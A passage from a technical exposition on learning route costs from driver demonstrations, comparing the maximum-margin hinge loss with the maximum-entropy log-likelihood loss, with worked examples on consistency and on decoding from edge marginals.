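c·y′ − L(y′, y) = the sum of (c_e − 1 + y_e) y′_e over all edges

The right-hand side is the cost of y′ on a map where the cost of every edge not in the demonstration is reduced by 1. Finding the y′ that minimizes it is therefore another shortest-path problem.

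Intersection over union can't be written as a sum over edges, because the effect of one shared edge depends on how many edges the whole plan has. A loss that counts only exact matches doesn't work either. It would subtract the same amount from the cost of every path except the demonstrated one, and in general no set of per-edge amounts does that. Any loss that gives each edge a fixed value is allowed. The smoothed mismatch in *Learning to Search* rises gradually from 0 on the demonstrated path to 1 farther away, and it takes no more planning effort than the plain count of mismatched edges.

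### The loss without the margin

Removing L from the definition leaves c·y minus the minimum path cost. This is the suboptimality loss of inverse optimization, which measures how far the demonstrated path is from optimal under the learned costs. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) adds a margin to this loss and calls the result the augmented suboptimality loss. The paper notes that its method is equivalent to maximum margin planning when the costs are linear, the penalty on the weights is Euclidean and the margin counts differing edges.

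Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that swapping the learned cost function and the true cost function c* turns true-cost regret into the suboptimality loss. The swap makes the loss convex in the learned costs and removes the need to know c*.

But a cost function that is zero everywhere has a suboptimality loss of zero on every example, so it is always a minimiser. Fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 excludes the zero vector but may still allow all the routes to tie. If every edge on Map 1 has the same positive cost, all three routes cost the same and the loss is still zero. On both maps, the expected suboptimality loss is zero only when all three routes tie, because each route has some drivers and any route that costs more than the cheapest adds to the loss.

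The margin removes this degenerate solution when drivers agree. On a map of disjoint four-edge routes, the zero cost function has a hinge loss of 4 on every demonstration, and a cost function that separates the demonstrated path from the others by the full margin has a loss of 0. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also give a geometric reason for a margin. The cost vectors that make every demonstration optimal form a cone, and on its boundary some other path ties with a demonstration. A cost vector well inside the cone still makes the demonstrations optimal after a small change in the data. In one set of their simulations, where the experts solve mixed-integer programs, the augmented loss did better than the plain suboptimality loss on all three performance measures.

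### The hinge is at least the mismatch

Let ŷ be the path that the planner returns on the unaltered costs. Since ŷ is a cheapest path, c·y − c·ŷ is at least zero. Therefore

L(ŷ, y) ≤ c·y − c·ŷ + L(ŷ, y) ≤ S(c, y)

The last inequality holds because ŷ is one of the paths over which S takes its maximum. The structured hinge is therefore an upper bound on the mismatch in the sense of the previous section, however the planner breaks ties. Ratliff and colleagues' simplest online guarantee assumes that some cost function brings the hinge to zero on every example.

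A matching bound holds in the other direction when the mismatch is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, as it does whenever all routes have the same number of edges. Suppose each edge costs 0 if a chosen path z uses it and 1 otherwise. The cost of every path is then its mismatch with z, so z has the lowest cost. The hinge loss for a demonstration y is L(y, z) plus the maximum of L(y′, y) − L(y′, z) over paths y′. By the triangle inequality, this maximum is L(y, z), reached at y′ = z. These full-margin costs for z therefore give a hinge loss of exactly twice the mismatch between z and y.

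The lowest expected hinge therefore lies between the lowest expected mismatch and twice that value. If it equals the upper bound, the full-margin costs for the Bayes-optimal plan are among the minimisers of the expected hinge. On both maps in the running example it is below the upper bound, so some other cost vector has a lower expected hinge than the full-margin costs.

### Map 1 ends in a three-way tie

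On Map 1, no two routes share an edge, and drivers take A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. If all three routes cost the same, then for every demonstration there is another route with the same cost and a mismatch of 4. The hinge loss is therefore 4 for every driver, and its expected value is also 4.

The best plan is A. Suppose the costs rank A first by the full margin, with a cost of 0 for A and 4 for each of B and C. The hinge loss is then 0 for drivers who take A and 4 − 0 + 4 = 8 for the 60% who take B or C. The expected hinge loss is 0.60 × 8 = 4.8, which is higher than if all three routes had the same cost.

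Small moves from the tie show why. Lowering the cost of A by g reduces the loss by g for the 40 per cent who take A and raises it by g for the other 60 per cent, so the expected hinge rises by 0.2g. Raising the cost of C, the least popular route, does not help either. The hinge depends only on the strongest rival, and drivers on A still have B as a rival, while drivers on B still have A. Their losses therefore stay at 4, and the loss for drivers on C goes up.

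To prove that 4.0 is the minimum, match each driver with another who took a different route. Match 22 per cent of all drivers, from those on A, with 22 per cent on B. Match the remaining 18 per cent on A with 18 per cent on C, and the remaining 10 per cent on B with 10 per cent on C. For a driver on A and a partner on B,

S(c, A) + S(c, B) ≥ (c_A − c_B + 4) + (c_B − c_A + 4) = 8

The costs cancel within each pair, so the pair's average loss is at least 4 for any cost function. Every driver has a partner, so the expected hinge loss is also at least 4. It equals 4 only if each driver's partner takes one of that driver's strongest rival routes. Since all three kinds of pair are present, the three routes must then have equal costs. This tie is the only minimiser, up to adding the same amount to all three costs.

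The planner then has no basis for choosing A and may return C, whose expected mismatch is 2.88, compared with 2.40 for A. Cost functions very close to the tie can also give C the strictly lowest cost. If C's cost is 0.001 lower than the others', the expected hinge loss is only 0.00044 above its minimum.

The excess mismatch can be much larger with other probabilities. If 49 per cent of drivers take A, 49 per cent take B and 2 per cent take C, the same matching argument shows that the three-way tie is still optimal. A planner that breaks the tie by choosing C has an expected mismatch of 3.92 edges, against 2.04 for A or B. As the shares of A and B approach one half each, the excess approaches two edges on routes of four edges, so minimising the hinge loss cannot guarantee an excess below two edges.

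Regularisation cannot break the tie, because the zero weight vector already minimises the hinge and has the smallest possible norm. On Map 1, disagreement thus brings back the degenerate solution that the margin was supposed to remove. Squaring the hinge, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their 2006 experiments, doesn't move the minimum on this map either, because all three losses equal 4 at the tie and squaring multiplies every slope there by the same factor.

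### Map 2 comes out nearly right

On Map 2 the probabilities are the same, but B and C differ by only one edge. The expected hinge is again 4 when the costs are equal. Raising the cost of A by g increases the loss to 4 + g for the 40 per cent on A and reduces it to 4 − g for the 60 per cent on B and C. The expected hinge becomes 4 − 0.2g, so this time raising the cost of A lowers it.

Raising g, the amount by which A costs more than B and C, reduces the expected hinge only up to g = 3. At that point the loss for drivers on B and C is 1, and raising A's cost further does not reduce it, because the other of these two bridges has the same cost and a mismatch of 1. The expected hinge is then 0.40 × 7 + 0.60 × 1 = 3.4. The matching from Map 1 shows that no cost function does better. The pairs that include a driver on A contain 80 per cent of all drivers and have an average loss of at least 4,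 and the pairs of B with C contain the other 20 per cent and have an average loss of at least 1, so the expected hinge is at least 0.80 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 = 3.4.

| Map | Costs of A, B, C | Hinge if the driver took A, B, C | Expected hinge | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4 | **4.00** | any route |
| 1 | 0, 4, 4 | 0, 8, 8 | 4.80 | A |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 7, 1, 1 | **3.40** | B or C |
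| 2 | 4, 0, 1 | 8, 0, 2 | 3.76 | B |

The planner now takes the road that B and C share and chooses a bridge by its tie-breaking rule. Its expected mismatch is 1.88 or 1.92, so it is at most 0.04 edges worse than the best plan. The margin causes this improvement by bringing the overlap between routes into the surrogate.

The hinge loss would still lead to a worse plan than the best one if the probabilities changed slightly. Its minimiser on Map 2 is the same whenever each route has a probability above zero and below one half. If the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.49, 0.26 and 0.25, the best plan is A, with an expected mismatch of 2.04. The hinge loss still gives A a cost 3 higher than the others, so the planner returns B or C, with expected mismatches of 2.21 and 2.22.

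*On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2022) proves a general formula behind these calculations. The lowest expected hinge is the highest average mismatch from pairing demonstrators with one another, where partners may have taken the same path. The lowest expected mismatch comes from comparing all demonstrators with a single plan. The hinge fails when these two quantities are incompatible.

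### A condition on every three outputs

Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach use this formula to find which task losses the hinge can handle. Their theorem covers any symmetric loss that is zero only for a correct prediction, with more than two possible outputs. If the hinge is consistent, the task loss must be a distance, and for every three outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃ there must be an output z with

L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂)
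L(y₁, y₃) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₃)
L(y₂, y₃) = L(y₂, z) + L(z, y₃)

In other words, z lies between each pair of the three outputs. If z is one of the three, they lie on a line with z in the middle.

Neither map satisfies the condition. Each has only three routes, so z must be one of them. On Map 1, B can be in the middle only if the distance from A to C is 4 + 4 = 8 edges, but it is 4. The other two choices fail in the same way. On Map 2, B or C can be in the middle only if the distance between the other two routes is 4 + 1 = 5, but it is 4. A can be in the middle only if the distance from B to C is 4 + 4 = 8, but it is 1.

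The proof depends on which mixes of drivers make each route the best plan. For each route, these mixes form a region with flat sides and corners. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that consistency allows corners only where everyone takes one route or where drivers split evenly between two. But on Map 1, the three regions meet at a corner where the shares are one third each, and on Map 2 at one where they are 7/15, 4/15 and 4/15. Near such a point, a tiny change in the shares can make any of the three routes the best plan, while the minimiser of the hinge stays the same. If one route lay exactly between the other two, the meeting point would move to an even split between the outer two and the conflict would disappear.

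The condition is hard to meet in road networks. Suppose that all routes have the same number of edges and that three of them share no edges with one another. An output z between each pair would have to share half its edges with each of the three. That is impossible, because the shared edges would add up to one and a half times the length of z, so any such network fails the condition. The exact-match loss also fails it whenever there are more than two outputs.

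Symmetry matters too, because the mismatch counts only edges in the planned path. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers take an eight-edge route and the rest take a four-edge route that shares no edges with it. Planning the long route has an expected mismatch of 0.40 × 8 = 3.2, and planning the short one has 0.60 × 4 = 2.4. The short route is better by this count, but the hinge is lowest when the long route is cheaper by 4, so the hinge fails even with only two routes and a clear majority. One remedy is to count the edges that appear in exactly one of the two paths, which gives 12 in both directions and makes the majority's route the best plan. As Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues note, this count is also linear in the path vector. Using it in training means subtracting 1 from the cost of every edge off the demonstration and adding 1 to the cost of every edge on it.

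### Is the condition enough?

Nowak-Vila and colleagues left open whether the hinge is consistent for every task loss that satisfies the triple condition. They showed that it is consistent for tree distances, where the outputs are the nodes of a tree and the loss is the length of the path between two nodes. The standard example is a rating scale, whose tree is a chain.

In their August 2026 preprint, *Common Geodesics Do Not Guarantee Fisher Consistency of the Structured SVM*, Fei and Luo answer the open question in the negative and correct the result on trees. Their smallest counterexample has four outputs, a centre O and three leaves. Each leaf is at distance 1 from O and distance 2 from the other leaves, so O lies between every pair of leaves. Suppose demonstrators choose each leaf with probability 1/3 and never choose O. Predicting O then has an expected loss of 1, compared with 4/3 for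 predicting a leaf.

The full-margin costs for O, which are 0 for O and 1 for each leaf, give the minimum expected hinge of 2. Costs of 1 for O and 0 for each leaf also give 2, because each leaf then has another leaf at the same cost and distance 2. Under these second costs, every lowest-cost output is wrong. The earlier proof showed that the full-margin costs are optimal and lead to the right output, but it did not cover the other minimisers.

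Fei and Luo prove that the hinge with the usual lowest-cost rule is consistent for a tree distance if and only if the tree is a chain. For branching trees, it fails only when some output has probability zero, as O does above. This case matters for routes because many valid paths on a road network have no drivers. Some other rule for turning costs into outputs would be calibrated on any tree, but Fei and Luo leave its explicit form as an open problem. For distances that are not tree distances, they find failures even when every output has positive probability, including one with only five outputs.

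### When one path has a majority

The most practically useful positive result concerns the demonstrators rather than the task loss. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the hinge is consistent for any task loss that is a distance, provided the dominant path condition holds, meaning that in each context the demonstrators choose one path at least half the time. Yufeng Liu had earlier proved this for the exact-match loss.

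On Map 1 with probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the full-margin costs for A now give an expected hinge of 0.40 × 8 = 3.2, while the three-way tie still gives 4.0. Matching shows that 3.2 is the minimum. Every driver on B or C can be paired with a driver on A, and these pairs contain 80 per cent of drivers, with an average loss of at least 4. The remaining 20 per cent are all on A and can be paired only with each other, so the bound on their loss is 0. Reaching the minimum requires a hinge of 0 for demonstrations of A, so A must have a lower cost than every other route by the full margin. The planner therefore returns A, which is the best plan.

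The same argument works for any distance. If more than half of the drivers take one path, some of them can't be paired with a driver on another path, and their loss must be zero at the optimum. This path is also the best plan because of the triangle inequality. Another path z is better by at most the distance between the two paths for any driver who avoids the dominant path, and it is worse by that full distance for everyone on the dominant path.

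At exactly one half, the guarantee fails if the planner can break ties against A. With shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 on Map 1, the expected hinge is 4.0 for any gap from 0 to 4 in favour of A, and at a gap of 0 the planner may return C. Just above one half, the guarantee is weak. If A has a share of 0.51, the expected hinge at the three-way tie is only 0.08 above the minimum, compared with 0.8 for a share of 0.60, so training has to get closer to the minimum before the planner reliably picks A.

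A robot that learns from one careful expert probably comes close to satisfying the condition. That may be partly why the method worked in field trials over hundreds of kilometres of natural terrain.

When drivers vary too much for the condition to hold, combining several recorded trips in each context can make the training data less noisy. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) shows that the max-margin loss gains consistency guarantees once the number of labels combined into each aggregated label is on the order of the logarithm of the number of outputs. For a network with 1,024 paths, the natural logarithm is about 7. The method of combining trips matters, because choosing the most frequent route would give A on Map 2, where B is the best plan. Nowak-Vila and colleagues instead change the loss itself, in two variants called restricted-max-margin and max-min-margin.

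### Majorities at each junction

These theorems, like the definition of calibration, assume that training can set each output's cost independently to any value. This holds on the two maps, but a larger network usually has far more paths than edges, so the costs of different paths constrain each other. The hinge loss can then perform better than the theorems suggest.

One of Fei and Luo's counterexamples can be read as a road with three forks in a row. Each fork has two single-edge options, 0 and 1, which rejoin before the next fork, so there are eight routes. Routes 000, 101 and 110 each have probability 2/11, and the other five have 1/11 each. At the first fork, 6/11 of drivers take option 1, and at the second and third forks, 6/11 take option 0, so the best plan is 100. This network satisfies the triple condition, since taking the majority option of any three routes at each fork gives a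 route between every pair. Yet Fei and Luo find a minimiser of the hinge in which the lowest-cost routes are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all of which have a higher expected mismatch than 100.

Their minimiser gives a cost of 0 to routes with an even number of 1s and a cost of 1 to the rest. No set of edge costs can produce these route costs, because routes 000 and 110 together use the same edges as routes 100 and 010. The two pairs must therefore have the same total cost, but here the totals are 0 and 2.

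With edge costs, the hinge on this network is a sum of terms, one for each fork, because a rival route can take either option at each fork, independently of the others. Minimising its expected value therefore means minimising an ordinary two-route hinge at every fork, which is a calibrated loss. The planner then takes the majority's option at each fork and returns 100.

The same is true for any number of two-way forks in a row, even when no complete route is common. Suppose that 80 per cent of drivers take the more popular option at each of ten forks, independently of their other choices. The most frequent route has probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, far below what the dominant path condition requires, but the hinge still leads to the best plan because one option has a majority at every fork.

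If one of the forks has three disjoint options and none attracts half of the drivers, the tie from Map 1 recurs there, whatever happens on the rest of the route. Most road networks are also not simple chains of forks, because a choice at one junction often determines which junctions the driver can reach next. The hinge loss then no longer splits into independent parts, and a majority at each junction is not enough to justify it.

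## The maximum-entropy log-likelihood loss

The hinge loss ends in a tie on Map 1 because no cost function can make three demonstrated routes each cheaper than the other two. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that maximum margin planning has trouble more generally when no single cost function makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, which is common when drivers are imperfect or the data lack relevant features. They proposed treating the demonstrated path as a random draw in which every path is possible but cheaper paths are more probable, so the model also has to fit the disagreement between drivers.

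### The path distribution

The derivation starts from the average feature totals of drivers' paths in some context, for example 3 km of motorway and five left turns. Many probability distributions over paths have these averages, and most favour some paths for no reason found in the data. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution that spreads probability most evenly while matching the averages. Entropy, the sum of −p(y) log p(y) over all paths y, measures this evenness.

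Write F(y) for the feature totals of path y. The task is to maximise the entropy subject to two constraints: the expected value of F equals the demonstrated average, and the probabilities sum to one. With a list of multipliers w for the first constraint and a multiplier ν for the second, setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

−log p(y) − 1 − w·F(y) − ν = 0

so p(y) is proportional to exp(−w·F(y)). The multipliers play the role of feature weights, and w·F(y) is the cost of the path. For any edge costs c, linear in features or not, the model is

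p(y | c) = exp(−c·y) / Z(c)

where Z(c), the partition function, is the sum of exp(−c·y′) over all paths y′ in Y(x). Paths of equal cost have equal probability, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by e, or about 2.7. The log-likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the demonstrated path's probability:

S(c, y) = c·y + log Z(c)

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is convex in the weights when costs are linear in them.

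If Z contained only the term for the lowest-cost path, the loss would be the suboptimality loss of inverse optimization, which is minimised by setting all costs to zero. The other terms in Z remove that degenerate solution. On Map 1, zero costs give each route a probability of one third and a loss of log 3, about 1.10 nats, while a cost function that makes the more common routes more probable has a lower loss. Training also determines the scale of the costs. Doubling them all leaves the planner's choice unchanged but makes the lowest-cost path more probable, so the learned cost differences are larger when drivers are more consistent.

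Economists call the same formula multinomial logit. Lin, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, treat its loss as part of a larger family, the Fenchel–Young losses. They also list a known restriction of the model, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options exist.

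This restriction matters when routes overlap. On a map shaped like Map 2, with three equally costly routes, the path model gives each route probability one third. Ziebart and colleagues compare this with a model that divides probability among the turns available at each junction, according to the cost of the best continuation. That model gives route A one half and the two routes that share a road one quarter each. They object that paths of equal cost should be equally probable. But in the path model, opening the second bridge raises the traffic on the shared road from one half to two thirds, even though a driver who likes A seems to have little reason to care about a second bridge somewhere else. A flexible cost function can correct for this by adding log 2 to the cost of each bridge, but a model with 22 weights may be unable to.

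### Demonstrated minus expected feature counts

Raising the cost of edge e by a small amount raises c·y only if the demonstrated path uses e. It also lowers log Z, because every path through e loses weight. The derivative of log Z is

−(the sum of y′_e exp(−c·y′) over all paths y′) / Z(c) = −p_e(c)

where p_e(c) is the edge marginal under the model, the probability that a path drawn from it uses e. The slope of the loss with respect to the cost of e is therefore y_e − p_e(c). When the cost of an edge is a weighted sum of its features, adding up these slopes, each multiplied by the features of its edge, gives

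gradient = F(y) − (the expected value of F under the model)

which is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. Ziebart and colleagues give the same expression as the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to reward weights. A reward is a negative cost and the loss is a negative log-likelihood, so the two changes of sign cancel.

If the gravel road (4 km of gravel, cost 8) and the muddy track (1 km of gravel and 2 km of mud, cost 9) from the previous section are the only two paths, the road has probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The expected lengths are then 3.19 km of gravel and 0.54 km of mud, and the gradient is (0.81, −0.54). This is the hinge gradient, (3, −2), multiplied by 0.27, the probability of the track. The hinge gradient becomes zero once the margin is met, while the log-likelihood gradient shrinks as the track becomes less probable but never reaches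 zero.

At the minimum, the average gradient over the training data is zero, so the model's expected feature totals equal the demonstrated ones. If the demonstrator's true cost is linear in the same features, this also limits the true cost of paths drawn from the model. If training can set each edge's cost freely, each edge acts as its own feature, so the model's edge marginals equal the demonstrated frequencies.

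For a neural network, y_e − p_e(c) is the error signal at each edge, and backpropagation passes it to the network's parameters. In *Watch This* (2016), Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner trained a convolutional network this way, with grid cells in place of edges. Their data were more than 25,000 short trajectories that 13 people drove in a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes. The error signal is close to zero wherever neither the demonstrators nor the model's own paths go. In a follow-up, *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (2016), Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner report that this leaves noise and phantom obstacles in the costs away from the demonstrated paths. They reduced the problem by first training the network to reproduce a hand-made cost map, which supplies a target for every cell.

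### Computing the edge marginals

Z and the marginals are sums over all paths, and there are too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the sums in two passes over the map. On a map without loops, the method works as follows.

1. Give each edge the weight exp(−c_e). The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its edges.
2. Pass backward from the goal. Set b = 1 at the goal. At every other junction, b is the sum, over the edges that leave it, of the edge's weight times the value of b at its far end. This is the total weight of all paths from that junction to the goal, so b at the start equals Z.
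3. Pass forward from the start in the same way. Set a = 1 at the start, and let a at every other junction be the total weight of all paths that reach it.
4. The marginal of an edge from u to v is a(u) × exp(−c_e) × b(v) / Z.

In Map 2, two of the shared edges lead up to the river and the third leads from the far bank to the goal. If every edge costs 1 except B's bridge, which costs 1.223, and C's bridge, which costs 1.357, then b is 0.368 on the far bank and (0.294 + 0.258) × 0.368 = 0.203 on the near bank. At the start, the shared road contributes e^(−2) × 0.203 = 0.0275 and route A contributes e^(−4) = 0.0183, so Z is 0.0458. Each edge of A has a marginal of 0.0183/0.0458 = 0.40, and each shared edge has a marginal of 0.60. The same rule gives 0.32 for B's bridge and 0.28 for C's.

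Each pass visits every edge once. On a road network with loops, the recursion also counts journeys that circle a block any number of times, and their total weight can be infinite. If every junction offers three onward turns, the number of such journeys roughly triples with each edge, so the sum diverges once the cost per edge falls below about log 3, or 1.10. Ziebart and colleagues note that positive costs alone do not prevent this. Their algorithm stops after a large fixed number of steps. For the taxi data, they also restricted the model to a smaller class of reasonably good paths, which was faster and limited the cycles. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies estimating Z as the main computational difficulty of the method in large or continuous domains.

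Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithms of 2008 and 2010 compute the marginals only approximately, and report that the original authors confirmed this. Their exact version accepts demonstrations of different lengths. Its basic form has a running time that grows with the square of the longest demonstration's length, but adding a state where finished paths wait at no cost until all have the same length makes the growth linear. Exact marginals improved the learned rewards in their experiments, although they acknowledge that approximate ones often generalise well enough. Accuracy matters more if the planner relies on the marginals, as it does in the repair described below.

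### Random transitions

An action may not lead where the agent intended, for example when a ferry is cancelled or a robot's wheels slip. The 2008 model accounts for this by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of the random outcomes along it. Osa and colleagues point out that this adds a bias, because the modelled agent is in effect also rewarded for probable transitions.

Suppose a ferry costs 0 half the time and 10 the other half, while a bridge always costs 2. The ferry's total weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e^(−10), or about 0.50, and the bridge's is e^(−2), or about 0.14. The ferry costs 5 on average, yet the model predicts that 79 per cent of drivers will take it, because the model treats the zero-cost crossing as a path that drivers can choose.

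*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaces the entropy with causal entropy, which conditions each action only on what the agent has observed so far. The backward pass then averages the logarithms of the future weights over the random outcomes, whereas the earlier model averaged the weights themselves. The ferry's weight becomes e^(−5), and its share falls to about 5 per cent. The two models are identical when every action has only one possible outcome, as on the maps used here.

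### An upper bound that rarely helps

Suppose that the planner returns ŷ but the demonstrator took a different path y. Since ŷ has the lowest cost, it is at least as probable as y under the model. The two probabilities add up to at most one, so y has probability at most one half, and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If M is the largest possible mismatch, it follows that

L(ŷ, y) ≤ M × S(c, y) / log 2

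When the planner returns the demonstrated path, the left-hand side is zero, so the inequality holds for every demonstration. The bound can be informative when the expert is consistent. For example, if the average loss on new contexts is 0.05 nats and M is 4, the expected mismatch is at most 0.29 edges.

On Map 1 the bound is vacuous. The lowest attainable expected loss is the entropy of the drivers' own choices:

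−0.40 log 0.40 − 0.32 log 0.32 − 0.28 log 0.28 ≈ 1.09 nats

The bound is then 4 × 1.09/0.69, or about 6.3 edges, but no plan on this map can have a mismatch above 4. The calculation for Map 2 is the same because its route probabilities are the same.

The problem is worse on long routes because the loss adds up along the path. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the driver's choice at each of 20 junctions, the total loss is still 2.1 nats, three times log 2. On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, Ziebart and colleagues report an average log-probability of −6.85 for the demonstrated paths. If the logarithms are natural, this corresponds to a probability of about one in a thousand, and the bound is almost ten times the largest possible mismatch. However, the model's most probable path shared 79 per cent of its distance with the path driven, so the failure of the bound does not mean that the plans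 are poor.

### Correct probabilities and the wrong route

Let q be the drivers' true route probabilities in a context. The expected log-likelihood loss is

s(c, q) = (the entropy of q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the model's distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q_y log(q_y / p_y) over all paths. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The entropy does not depend on the costs. So if the cost function is flexible enough to reproduce q, the excess surrogate risk is exactly the divergence, and driving it to zero recovers the route probabilities.

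Both maps allow this because every route has an edge of its own. The cost of a route must equal the negative logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by all routes. The costs of 4, 4.223 and 4.357 for A, B and C in the forward-backward example above meet this requirement. These route costs determine the probabilities but not the costs of individual edges, since A's total of 4 could be split among its edges in any way. Lin and colleagues likewise distinguish recovering choice probabilities from recovering the parameters behind them.

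A planner that uses these costs directly returns A on both maps. A is the best plan on Map 1, but on Map 2 it is 0.52 edges worse than B (2.40 against 1.88), even though the excess surrogate risk is zero. The log-likelihood with the default decoding is therefore not calibrated for path mismatch. The hinge loss has problems on Map 1 instead.

The gap can be much wider than 0.52. If there are ten bridges instead of two, with 9 per cent of drivers taking each and 10 per cent taking A, the most probable route is still A, and its expected mismatch is 0.90 × 4 = 3.60. A plan that takes the shared road and any one bridge has an expected mismatch of 0.10 × 4 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.21, so the gap is 2.39. As the number of bridges grows and A's share shrinks towards zero, the gap approaches three edges on four-edge routes.

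When the dominant path condition holds and the mismatch is a distance, the default decoding is sound because the most probable route is also the best plan, by the triangle-inequality argument given for the hinge. With shares of exactly 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 on Map 1, the hinge can end in a tie between the routes, but the log-likelihood still gives A strictly the lowest cost. The default decoding is also right when only an exact match counts. It goes wrong when probability is divided among many similar routes, as it usually is in a city.

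### Planning on the edge marginals

A better decoding rule can use the edge marginals p_e, which the forward-backward passes compute from the trained model. The expected mismatch of a plan is the sum of 1 − p_e over its edges. The repaired planner therefore evaluates the learned costs for the current context, runs the two passes to get the marginals, and searches for the shortest path with 1 − p_e as the cost of each edge. If the marginals are correct, this path is the Bayes-optimal plan.

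On Map 2, the routes then cost 2.40, 1.88 and 1.92, which are their expected mismatches, so the planner returns B.

| Route | Learned cost, both maps | Sum of 1 − p_e, Map 1 | Sum of 1 − p_e, Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **4.000** | **2.40** | 2.40 |
| B | 4.223 | 2.72 | **1.88** |
| C | 4.357 | 2.88 | 1.92 |

The learned costs are the same on both maps, so the overlap between routes enters only when the planner converts them into marginals.

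Nowak-Vila and colleagues explain in general terms why this works. Path mismatch equals the number of edges in the plan minus the number it shares with the demonstration, so its expected value depends on the drivers' behaviour only through the edge marginals. Any surrogate whose minimiser determines those marginals gives a consistent method when combined with a matching decoding rule. The log-likelihood meets this condition, but the hinge does not, because different probabilities can give it the same minimiser.

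The method does not need correct route probabilities. On a larger network, edge costs usually cannot reproduce every distribution over routes, but training still matches the marginals if it can set each edge cost freely. In Fei and Luo's example, a road has three forks in a row. Only 1/11 of drivers take route 100, but the best edge-cost model gives it a probability of (6/11)³, or about 0.16, because it treats the choices at the three forks as independent. The model still reproduces the 6/11 share for the more popular option at each fork, so planning on the marginals returns 100, the best plan.

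When the model has only a few feature weights, training matches feature totals rather than individual edges, and the repair can fail. Suppose the three routes on Map 2 have the same feature totals, so the model must give each a probability of one third. Planning on the marginals then favours the shared road whichever routes the drivers take. If the drivers' shares are 0.49, 0.26 and 0.25, the best plan is A, and planning on the marginals makes the same mistake as the hinge loss.

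### How small the excess loss must be

Training never reaches the minimum exactly. Pinsker's inequality shows how much the remaining error can matter. It bounds the total difference between two distributions by their divergence:

(the sum of |q_y − p_y| over all paths) ≤ √(2 KL(q ‖ p))

Let ŷ be the best plan under the model's distribution p, and y° the best plan under the drivers' distribution q. Let ℓ_p and ℓ_q be the expected mismatch under p and q, respectively.

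1. Because ŷ is the best plan under p, ℓ_p(ŷ) − ℓ_p(y°) is at most zero.
2. Subtracting this quantity from the excess mismatch ℓ_q(ŷ) − ℓ_q(y°) therefore cannot make the excess smaller. The result is the sum over paths of (q_y − p_y) × (L(ŷ, y) − L(y°, y)).
3. Each mismatch lies between 0 and M, so the second factor lies between −M and M. The sum is at most M times the total difference between q and p.
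4. By Pinsker's inequality,

excess mismatch ≤ M √(2 × excess log-likelihood loss)

When edge costs cannot reproduce q, the same argument works with q replaced by the best distribution that edge costs can produce. That distribution has the same edge marginals as q, so every plan has the same expected mismatch under both. The excess loss is then the model's divergence from this best distribution. Because the square root is concave, the bound also holds for averages over contexts.

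The result bounds the calibration function by H(ε) ≥ ε²/(2M²). With M = 4, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 edges with this bound requires an excess loss of at most (0.1/4)²/2, or about 0.0003 nats. On Map 1, this demanding target corresponds to misjudging A's share by little more than one percentage point. Zero costs, which ignore the demonstrations, are only 0.011 nats above the minimum there.

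The bound is fairly tight on Map 2. The planner returns A there, an error of 0.52 edges, only if the model's excess loss is at least about 0.0096 nats, and the formula rules out an error of that size when the excess loss is below 0.0085 nats. The bound is looser on long routes because M grows with route length. For a row of ten two-way forks, M is 10, but applying the inequality to each fork separately and combining the results replaces the factor of 10 with √10, or about 3.2.

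A practitioner cannot check the condition directly. Held-out demonstrations give an estimate of the loss, but the excess is the loss minus its lowest attainable value, which depends on the unknown randomness of the drivers. In the Milton Keynes experiments, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that starting from the hand-made cost map lowered the negative log-likelihood by less than 2 per cent, from 47.5 to 46.8. The distance between the demonstrated paths and paths sampled from the model fell by 17 per cent, from 0.218 to 0.182. The drop in negative log-likelihood is more than two thousand times the 0.0003 nats in the example above, which suggests that ordinary training may be far from the range in which the guarantee is precise. The distance comparison did not test either decoding rule, because it used sampled paths rather than planned ones.

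### What is lost when costs depend on the trip

The repaired costs are specific to one start and goal, unlike the learned costs, which apply to any trip on the map. Ziebart and colleagues could learn one set of weights from thousands of taxi journeys because the weights do not depend on the destination. The marginals do, since a street that nearly everyone uses to reach the airport may be useless for reaching the harbour. The Pittsburgh network has over 300,000 road segments and so about 90 billion pairs of start and goal, which is too many to store a separate cost map for each.

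A planner can compute the marginals on request, but this loses part of the speed that made learned costs attractive. A* searches a fraction of the map, whereas the two passes have to cover every edge with appreciable probability, although one backward pass can be reused for every trip to the same goal. Engineers would also have to change the planning software. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner consider it an advantage of learned cost maps that existing planning systems can use them directly.

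The repaired costs are also harder to interpret. A learned cost can be expressed in seconds per mile or per turn and checked against common sense, but 1 − p_e is close to 1 for every edge that drivers avoid on this trip, whether it is a swamp or a good road that leads the wrong way. If a road closes, the planner has to run the two passes again, because the drivers who would have used it will spread over other routes.

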